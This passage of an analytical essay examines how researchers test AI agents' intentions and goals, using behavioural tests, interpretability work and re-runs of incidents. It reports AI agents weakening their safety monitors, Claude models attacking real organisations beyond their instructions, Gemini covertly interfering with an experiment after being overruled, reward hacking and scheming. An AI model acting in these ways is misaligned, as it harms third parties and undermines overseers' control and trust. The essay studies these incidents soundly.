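Ward and colleagues build on this idea but reject a later part of the 2018 account. According to them, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if it is the best possible outcome. Suppose the best result for our program is that the rival crashes by itself before the program has to take any risk. The earlier definition could then imply that the program intends the crash, which it had no influence over, but not the shutdown it caused. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends only what it believes its decision affects, which seems clearly better.

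Both accounts judge what an agent intended by comparing what it did with a chosen set of alternatives, and the choice of alternatives can change the verdict. A program that shuts down its rival may count as intending both to publish the report and to publish it on time if the alternative is doing nothing. If the alternative is asking the person in charge, which would have delayed publication by an hour, the program counts as intending only to publish on time. The second comparison is more useful for judging whether the shutdown was excusable, because avoiding an hour's delay is a much weaker reason for it than avoiding the loss of the report.

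The term "side effect" may also sound more innocent than it should. Ward and colleagues' account covers what lawyers call direct intent. The law sometimes also recognises indirect intent, which covers nearly certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers on a plane that someone blows up for the insurance. If the program had the information that deleting the folder would crash the rival, we could call the crash a side effect and still object to it.

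### Testing intentions from outside

We can't easily examine what a model believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that relies only on behaviour. If a system changes course when someone guarantees an outcome, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. They discuss a program that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

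They also tried the method on the language model GPT-4. When told to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user had said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting, so it wasn't trying to elicit just any fruit. When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to elicit "monkey".

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped translating once he had the knowledge. More likely, the extra sentence drew the model's attention to the explosive. Ward and colleagues leave open whether this changed the model's understanding of what it was translating or how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness.

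The same problem could spoil an experiment on rivals, because a message that the memory is already free might also signal that somebody is watching the server. Testers would need a control message that draws just as much attention to the server without guaranteeing any goal the model might have, much as "apple" was the control for "banana".

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition if the system always adapts in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. GPT-4 meets this condition only roughly at best. The test is therefore more reliable for simple choices that a model handles well than for situations that confuse it.

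### The rats that stopped pressing

Psychologists have used a very similar test on animals for decades. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment in which hungry rats pressed a lever to get one kind of food pellet and received a second kind whatever they did. The researchers then took the lever away and made one kind of pellet repulsive to each rat by following it with an injection that caused nausea. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for the rest it was the second kind.

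Finally, the researchers returned the lever but gave no pellets. The rats that had come to dislike the pellet they used to earn pressed the lever less than the others did.

If reward had only created a habit of pressing, both groups should have pressed equally. General sickness can't explain the difference either, because both groups had been ill. Pressing no longer produced pellets, so the rats couldn't have learned during the test that it now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Researchers therefore treat this method, called outcome devaluation, as a test of goal-directed action.

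The most useful lesson for software is that Adams and Dickinson tested their rats without giving them pellets. Suppose a program has often shut down rival programs to finish reports, and then learns that nobody wants the report it is working on. If it immediately stops shutting down rivals, it is behaving like the rats. If it stops only after several unwanted reports have received bad scores, it may just be unlearning a habit. As a control, testers could cancel a different report and check that the program still shuts down its rival.

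Testers can also change whether ending the rival frees memory. This tests whether the program has the information that the action leads to the result. Heyes and Dickinson required evidence both of this knowledge and of wanting the outcome, so testers need both kinds of change.

Adams found in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 food pellets by pressing a lever stopped pressing once he devalued the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. An action can therefore begin as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit without looking any different. If training has rewarded a model thousands of times for ending stray processes, its first response to a rival process may be a habit, even if the model can also plan.

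### A machine that works nothing out

All these experiments test a system by changing what it encounters and observing what it does. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could pass any such test without working anything out. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though its answers would be as good as an intelligent person's.

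A similar machine could remove obstacles by looking up the best command in a table of everything that could happen on a server. It would end a rival program whose memory it needed, but not if it received a message that the memory would stay locked. It would pass the test of Ward and colleagues and stop when the report lost its value. On the causal view it still wouldn't be acting for reasons, because no belief about memory or desire for a report would have caused its commands. Dennett's account, which relies on prediction, has more trouble excluding it.

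Nobody could build Block's table, because it would need too many entries. If a run has 40 steps and each can produce 100 results, there are 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible runs, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real models are far too small to store a separate answer for each, so when they succeed in a wide range of new situations, they must be working out at least some of their answers. Block needed the table only to be possible in principle, because his claim was about what intelligence is. For people investigating actual software, good behaviour is much stronger evidence about the inner process because the software can't be using a table that large.

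The programmers would also have had to work out every entry. Kenton and colleagues could say of the table, as they did of the thermostat, that it becomes an agent only if we include the people who made it.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also argue that behaviour can mislead us, and they set a condition on the mechanism itself. To have agency, a system must process information by rules that change as a result of its own activity. This rules out systems that only react to their input, and also systems that have a memory but fixed rules. It would exclude Block's table, but its implication for language models is unclear. A model's weights stay the same throughout a run, yet earlier input affects how it processes later input. The classes are hard to apply even to simple devices. Kagan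 and colleagues give on/off thermostats as an example of systems that only react, and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, as an example of systems with a memory but fixed rules.

### Searching and having been selected

Many systems between the table and a planner do some working out but never consider alternative plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network, but the network it selects may or may not be one.

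Suppose training rewards a model for finishing reports on crowded servers. Training could produce a network that predicts the results of ending a rival process, waiting, and using a backup, then picks the option with the best result. Or it could produce a network that follows rules of thumb that worked well on those servers, such as ending whatever process uses the most memory. Training has selected both networks for finishing reports, but only the first searches for ways to finish them. Hubinger and colleagues call the first a mesa-optimiser, meaning an optimiser produced by another optimiser.

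On an unfamiliar server, ending the largest process might also shut down the database. The agent following the rule of thumb would then fail, while the planner could anticipate the problem. But the planner might be more dangerous if training had given it a slightly wrong objective, because it could pursue that objective just as skilfully on the new server.

Agency may not require search in this strict sense. A tennis player returning a fast serve probably doesn't compare several plans, yet the return is an intentional action. A defender of the causal view can say that the player's aim still guides the stroke. The view requires only that something representing the goal and the situation controls what the system does, whether or not the system lists the alternatives first.

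Mathematical results give some reason to expect an agent to represent its situation. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt, shows how to reconstruct a causal model of the world from how a sufficiently adaptable agent's choices change. In its example, a doctor treats patients who may have either of two diseases. By curing one disease in the whole population and watching how the doctor's treatments change, an observer can work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other. In simulations, this method usually recovered the right causal structure, even from doctors who made a fair number of poor choices.

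A program that responded correctly to every change on a server would therefore carry a lot of information about how the server works. But we could extract the same information from Block's table, since it would make the same choices. The result shows what a capable agent's policy must contain, but not whether the program has a separate internal model that it consults before it acts.

### Looking inside language models

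Researchers have begun to look for plans directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", they found that features (patterns of activity inside the network) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line. The model produces one word at a time, so it could in principle have written most of that line before looking for a rhyme.

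The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to that word. This is much stronger evidence than merely finding the features, because a feature can be present without affecting what the model writes. The planned word influenced the words before it, which is the kind of cause that Davidson's view requires, though on a tiny scale.

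A network can plan without using language. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. They found representations of where the network was going to move and push boxes, and could change its route by altering them. This case is closer to removing obstacles, since a box pushed to the wrong place can block the way permanently. But a small network trained on one puzzle is very different from a model running commands on a server.

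Goals are harder to find than plans. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal features, but the team that could only talk to the model did not. This is encouraging for efforts to find goals by looking inside a model, though access to the training data was a big advantage, and researchers had deliberately put the objective there.

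None of this yet explains why an AI agent terminates a rival. The model needs only one line to finish a couplet, but a conflict over a server can last for hours, and the agent may store most of its plan in files outside the network. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Finding a goal inside the network wouldn't show where the goal came from, because a model must also represent an assigned goal to pursue it.

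A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers would look for whatever represents "the rival is using memory I need" in a model about to end a rival process, and change it to represent that the memory is free, without changing the server or the prompt. If the model then left the rival running, and altering unrelated features made no difference, that representation would be one of the causes of the removal. Researchers would still have to check that the edit changed the model's choice rather than merely disrupting it, as nerves disrupted the climber's grip.

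## Experiments on whose goal is served, and how firmly

Even if researchers found what inside a model made it end a rival process, they might still not know whose goal this served. Testers can find out only by creating situations where the model would behave differently depending on whether it was serving the user or some aim of its own.

### Four explanations of one removal

A manager tells a sales-report program to publish by nine, and it shuts down another program that is using the database. There are at least four explanations.

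The program may have taken the manager's instruction literally and, because the manager set no limits, treated it as permission to do anything that would get the report out. A new gardener makes the same mistake if he is told to clear everything growing on the patio and throws away the potted lemon tree.

The program may have a trained habit of finishing tasks. If training rewarded completed work often enough, the program may keep working even when its instructions give it a reason to stop. This habit is broader than a habit of ending stray processes, because it can involve any action that helps finish the task.

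The model may be playing a role taken from its training text, which includes many stories about rivals fighting over a machine. When placed in a similar situation, it may continue as a character in such a story would.

Alternatively, the agent may have a goal of its own, such as sole use of the server, which it would pursue without instructions or against them.

These explanations can overlap, since training could have taught the model a role that includes always finishing the job. Developers can't easily tell which applies. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's agents weakened systems that monitored them, and that the company then said in October 2026 that it could not yet tell overzealous obedience from a tendency to evade monitoring.

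### Five variations and what they predict

Testers could keep the server and the rival as they are and change one thing at a time:

1. Change the instruction. The manager cancels the report and asks for a list of public holidays, which doesn't need the database.
2. Make removal useless. The rival restarts at once whenever anything ends it, and the server's manual says so.
3. Offer a cheap permitted detour. The manager says that the program may take the figures from an up-to-date backup.
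4. Forbid removal outright.
5. Tell the program that the rival has equal authority, because a manager of the same rank gave it a task that also needs the database.

The entries in the table below are predictions from the four explanations, not findings. They assume that the program takes in the new information, that any role it is playing is that of a ruthless operator in a feud, and that any goal of its own is to have the server to itself.

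| Variation | Literal obedience | Habit of finishing tasks | Role taken from text | Goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instruction | Leaves the rival alone | Leaves it alone, perhaps after trying to finish the report first | Fights on unless the new request ends the feud | Goes on removing it |
| Make removal useless | Tries something else | Tries something else | May fight on, as characters in feuds do | Looks for a way to keep the rival out for good |
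| Offer a detour | Takes whichever way is quicker, here the backup | Takes the backup | May fight anyway | Removes the rival anyway |
| Forbid removal | Leaves the rival alone | Leaves it alone at first, then may drift back or find an exception | Depends on whether the character obeys orders | Removes it if it expects to get away with it |
| Give the rival equal authority | Carries on, since nobody has told it to stop | Carries on | Probably changes, because the feud is now a disagreement between colleagues | Carries on |

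The last column would be different for another goal. A program whose overriding goal was to stay switched on would use the backup and leave the rival alone. Testers therefore have to say in advance which goal they suspect, just as the sceptic about agency has to fix the target.

Obedience and the habit of finishing are the hardest to separate, because they differ only in the first and fourth variations, and only by degree. A single run won't do. Suppose that after a ban an obedient program still removes its rival in 5% of runs, through misunderstanding, while a program with the habit does so in 50%. If testers see three removals in ten runs, the likelihood ratio is

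(0.5³ × 0.5⁷) / (0.05³ × 0.95⁷) ≈ 11

in favour of the habit. The figures are invented, but they show that even a modest number of runs can help.

In the first variation, a model that drops the report when told to may still have other wants, as the discussion of retargeting showed.

### How hard models try at an assigned task

The table treats each explanation as all or nothing, but a system may also serve an assigned goal halfheartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it like this:

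goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that fully applies limited abilities to its goal can still score 1, whereas the maximum entropy measure described earlier would give it a low score for failing.

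The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. A model that measured each block once would put blocks of 8 and 8.5 centimetres in the wrong order about a third of the time, compared with about 4% of the time if it measured each block 16 times.

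Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's capability by first giving it the measuring job alone, then simulating the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16.5. The model has gained 1.5 centimetres over random out of a possible 2, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

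Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly on tasks that required gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Goal-directedness scores ranked the models in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed below its capability.

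One of the extra tests resembles James's. A tower of 15 blocks collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild mostly matched the main scores, except for the Gemini models. Another test counted how many measurements a model took before it settled on a height. Everitt and colleagues warn that this count doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. A long record of persistence can also reflect habit.

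The researchers ran these experiments in March and April 2025 on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiments measure commitment only to the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be lazy, or it may be serving another aim that training gave it, such as keeping its answers short. The score is the same either way, so it shows how firmly a model serves the assigned goal but not what competes with that goal.

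*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this gap by examining internal representations alongside behaviour and using settings with more than one goal. It does so because a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served those goals. The same objection applies to the five variations, because a program whose goal is to have the server to itself might obey a ban while somebody is watching.

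### Anthropic's re-runs of its own incidents

By 2026 the more pressing worry was that models would try too hard. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system, and the model attacked real organisations. In one incident, a Mythos 5 agent kept at a single exercise for almost 1,900 actions. None of the instructions said which systems were in bounds, so a plausible explanation is that the models were literally obeying an order that set no limits.

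Anthropic investigated three of the incidents by cutting the record off at an important moment, changing one detail, and letting the model continue from there many times. Several of these re-runs resemble the variations above, although the obstacle was a difficult exercise rather than a rival program.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When given more evidence that the company was real, the model still continued to engage with its system in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition in a message to the model cut it to zero. This test is roughly the fourth variation, and Opus 4.7 behaved as literal obedience predicts, going ahead when nobody had told it not to,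 hardly ever asking whether it was allowed to, and stopping when clearly forbidden.

Mythos 5 followed instructions less reliably. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had received, it stopped at once in 90% of re-runs. That fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, and to 40% after three turns.

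The reminder worked less well three turns later, although nobody had withdrawn it, which obedience alone wouldn't explain. Forgetting isn't a good explanation either, because the reminder was still in the text the model was working from, and most of the drop came after a single turn. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. That fits a habit of finishing tasks, and it also fits a role taken from text, because a language model tends to continue in the manner of what came just before. A strong goal of the model's own fits less well, because it wouldn't explain why the same words worked so much better when they came last.

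The third variation has a partial match too. An internal research model had lost contact with its target when the target machine shut down. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In re-runs from the moment it discovered the shutdown, the model always did this within four turns. In re-runs from a later point, after it had debated whether the internet it had reached was real, it did so within ten turns only 40% of the time. A model with its own desire for the hidden information probably wouldn't stop so readily, and one with an unbreakable habit of finishing wouldn't stop at all. But the option was only for tasks that had become impossible, so taking it could also count as finishing properly.

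Anthropic reports no re-runs that match the second or fifth variation. None made the attack useless while leaving everything else unchanged, and none gave the organisation under attack a claim equal to that of the model's own user.

### Reasons that did not guide the attack

The assessment identifies two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning. Recklessness is a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task.

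Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real. At first sight, this supports the role explanation, because someone who thinks they are in a game may play an attacker without meaning any harm.

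The re-runs make that explanation less convincing. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the target was real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of re-runs, about as often as before. On the causal view of agency, the stated belief probably didn't guide the behaviour, because it could change this much without affecting what the model did.

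The belief did matter in one case, when Anthropic inserted a line plainly stating that the target was on the public internet. The model then always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated one instead. It kept the assigned task and changed the means, as Romeo does at the wall.

In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Its tools for examining the models' internal activity weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

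It also found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, or of attempts to evade oversight. The finding fits the re-runs, but it is limited because these exercises contained nothing that would have rewarded a different goal, so an agent that had one might have behaved the same way. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to many more transcripts, for an initial eight weeks.

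### What changes in training can explain

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms turned up in around 2% to 4% of training episodes, for example when a model broke a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. These forms did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding them.

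Comparing two versions of Mythos 5 was more informative. Anthropic sometimes trains models on tasks that a legitimate barrier makes impossible, and rewards them only for accepting failure and leaving the barrier alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind and another without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now regards this as a mistake that probably made the model less safe. However, the second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which could have made it more likely to remove an obstacle instead of asking about it.

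A later experiment gave a wider range of such exercises to a copy of the model from halfway through training. The extra exercises seem to have reduced the bias. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe bias, the copy then averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for their common starting point.

This result fits the habit explanation, since the exercises reward stopping. But such training could also weaken a goal, change a role or teach a model to read its instructions less literally. The result shows that developers can change the behaviour, but not which of these four things they changed.

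Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task intends, is the main reason models differ in how often they try to leave their sandboxes. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, none of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed scoring carried it out in 38% of runs. It's unclear whether this training had made reward the model's goal or had taught it that breaking rules was normal in such tasks.

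In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are newer models. These rates may overstate what would happen in ordinary use, since the AI system running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

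### Tasks dropped in a truce

The truces of August 2026 present the opposite problem, because the agents gave up tasks they could have kept fighting for. But nothing suggests they did so to pursue a project of their own.

Suppose three members of a family each hire a decorator to paint the hall a different colour. The decorators spend a morning painting over one another's work before they realise what has happened, stop and phone the family. They have abandoned their instructions, but nobody would conclude that they had their own plans for the hall. They stopped because they worked out that their customers would not want them to keep undoing one another's work.

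In many of the truces, the agents seem to have kept the users' goal but changed their minds about what the users wanted. Anthropic describes agents that first assumed their rivals were hostile, then came to see them as following conflicting directives and asked for a human to step in. These agents were still serving the people who had instructed them, but less literally. Anthropic makes the same point with a request to buy new shoes, which carries unstated limits on size and price.

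Mythos 5 agents went further in the runs where they held a contest between the three languages and then adopted the winner. The losing agents gave up their users' instructions for an agreement that no user had made. Neither literal obedience nor a habit of finishing the assigned task can explain that. The agents may have been acting on a standard of fairness learned in training, or playing reasonable colleagues in a dispute, since stories about such disputes often end in a fair contest. An aim like "settle this by a rule we can all accept" would be the agents' own only in the sense that nobody had assigned it, and it would still come from training.

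Anthropic counts the different kinds of truce together, so we can't tell from its figures how often the agents deferred to people and how often they decided for themselves.

The fifth variation also happened by accident in the August runs, when the agents discovered during the conflict that their rivals had instructions too. According to the table, this discovery should change the behaviour only of a model playing a role. Many agents did change course, which is evidence against literal obedience, a simple habit of finishing and a wish to have the server to themselves. But in some runs the discovery came after hours of fighting, when an agent might have given up for other reasons. Testers could check whether the discovery itself changes behaviour by telling some groups of agents at the start that their rivals have instructions, and telling others only that the rivals exist.

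Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which mostly kept fighting, are harder to interpret. Anthropic says they escalated because they didn't consider what the others were trying to do. If that is right, they may have had the same priorities as the later models but not realised that the others were also working for someone.

### Agents that act against their instructions

The August experiment gave the agents no reason to oppose their users. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) created simulated workplaces where agents could do so. They distinguish harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions.

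In one simulation, an AI agent at a laboratory had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project's leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Most of the 11 other models sometimes interfered openly, but only one did anything covert, in a single run.

This looks like the fourth variation, with the outcome we would expect if the model had a goal of its own. But the goal may have come from the scenario. The simulation supplied a record of the agent's earlier objections, and Gemini pieced together its past from those messages. A model given a character with a history of objecting will probably keep objecting. Testers could delete the earlier objections and keep everything else the same to see whether the model would object unprompted.

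Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so mentioning a possible test made little difference, although 20 runs are too few to settle the matter. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that produced striking failures and sometimes adjusted them to particular models. Their rates therefore can't be used to rank the models.

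In another simulation, about a founder who was hiding a payment from investors, GPT-5.5 helped him in one run and refused in another. In a third, it warned the investors after he had told it to stop acting. The same model can thus look like an obedient tool or a rebel in the same scenario. It may be better to ask what leads GPT-5.5 to behave one way or the other than to ask which explanation is true of it in general.

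### Lessons from research on chimpanzees

An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on whether AI systems scheme has repeated mistakes from the 1960s and 1970s, when several psychologists thought that apes were learning human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan.

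Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every exchange and counted the signs. The recordings showed that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. Nobody had ruled out that he was simply producing signs until somebody gave him what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. In their most relevant example, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did. The study didn't rule out the simpler explanation that models tend to follow instructions. This is the first of the four explanations of a removal, and experimenters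 can easily design a test that instructs the model to do what they are testing for without noticing.

In 2025 researchers also disagreed about whether unclear instructions explained why some models had interfered with being shut down. To study conflicting instructions in general, Summerfield and colleagues suggest keeping the conflict but making the story harmless. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better, but nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. To test the role explanation in the same way, researchers could give three agents incompatible instructions for arranging a shared recipe collection, with the same opportunities to lock one another out. If these agents fought as often as the ones sharing the server did, the dramatic setting would be a poor explanation for the fighting.

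They also object to saying that models "understand that they are scheming". A good actor can play a gangster who injures his rivals, but we learn little from the performance about what the actor wants or what he'll do after the play.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies accepted much of this, including the need for better controls, but replied that the evidence a study needs depends on its purpose. Controls are essential for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave, because researchers can produce almost any behaviour by asking for it. One clear demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something sophisticated. And a single violation, however contrived the situation, refutes a developer's claim that its model always follows certain rules.

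The reply is right about the third kind of study, but it can't support a claim about whose goal a removal serves, because such a claim concerns what a model would do across different situations. Testing it requires the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Anthropic's September re-runs provide these better than its August experiment does, because they compare the same moment with and without a single change. The re-runs still rely on AI systems to classify most of the results, and Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than any one rate.

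The same researcher rejected the objection to mental language and used the actor comparison to argue against it. If a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, then those words are appropriate for the character, and most users interact with the assistant character that a model plays by default. An actor's deeds are confined to the play, but a software agent that plays a ruthless operator while it has access to a real server really does shut down the rival. Explaining the behaviour as role-play therefore still attributes goals to the character. Testers can measure how stable the character is by checking whether its goals stay the same when the story, the user and the instructions change.
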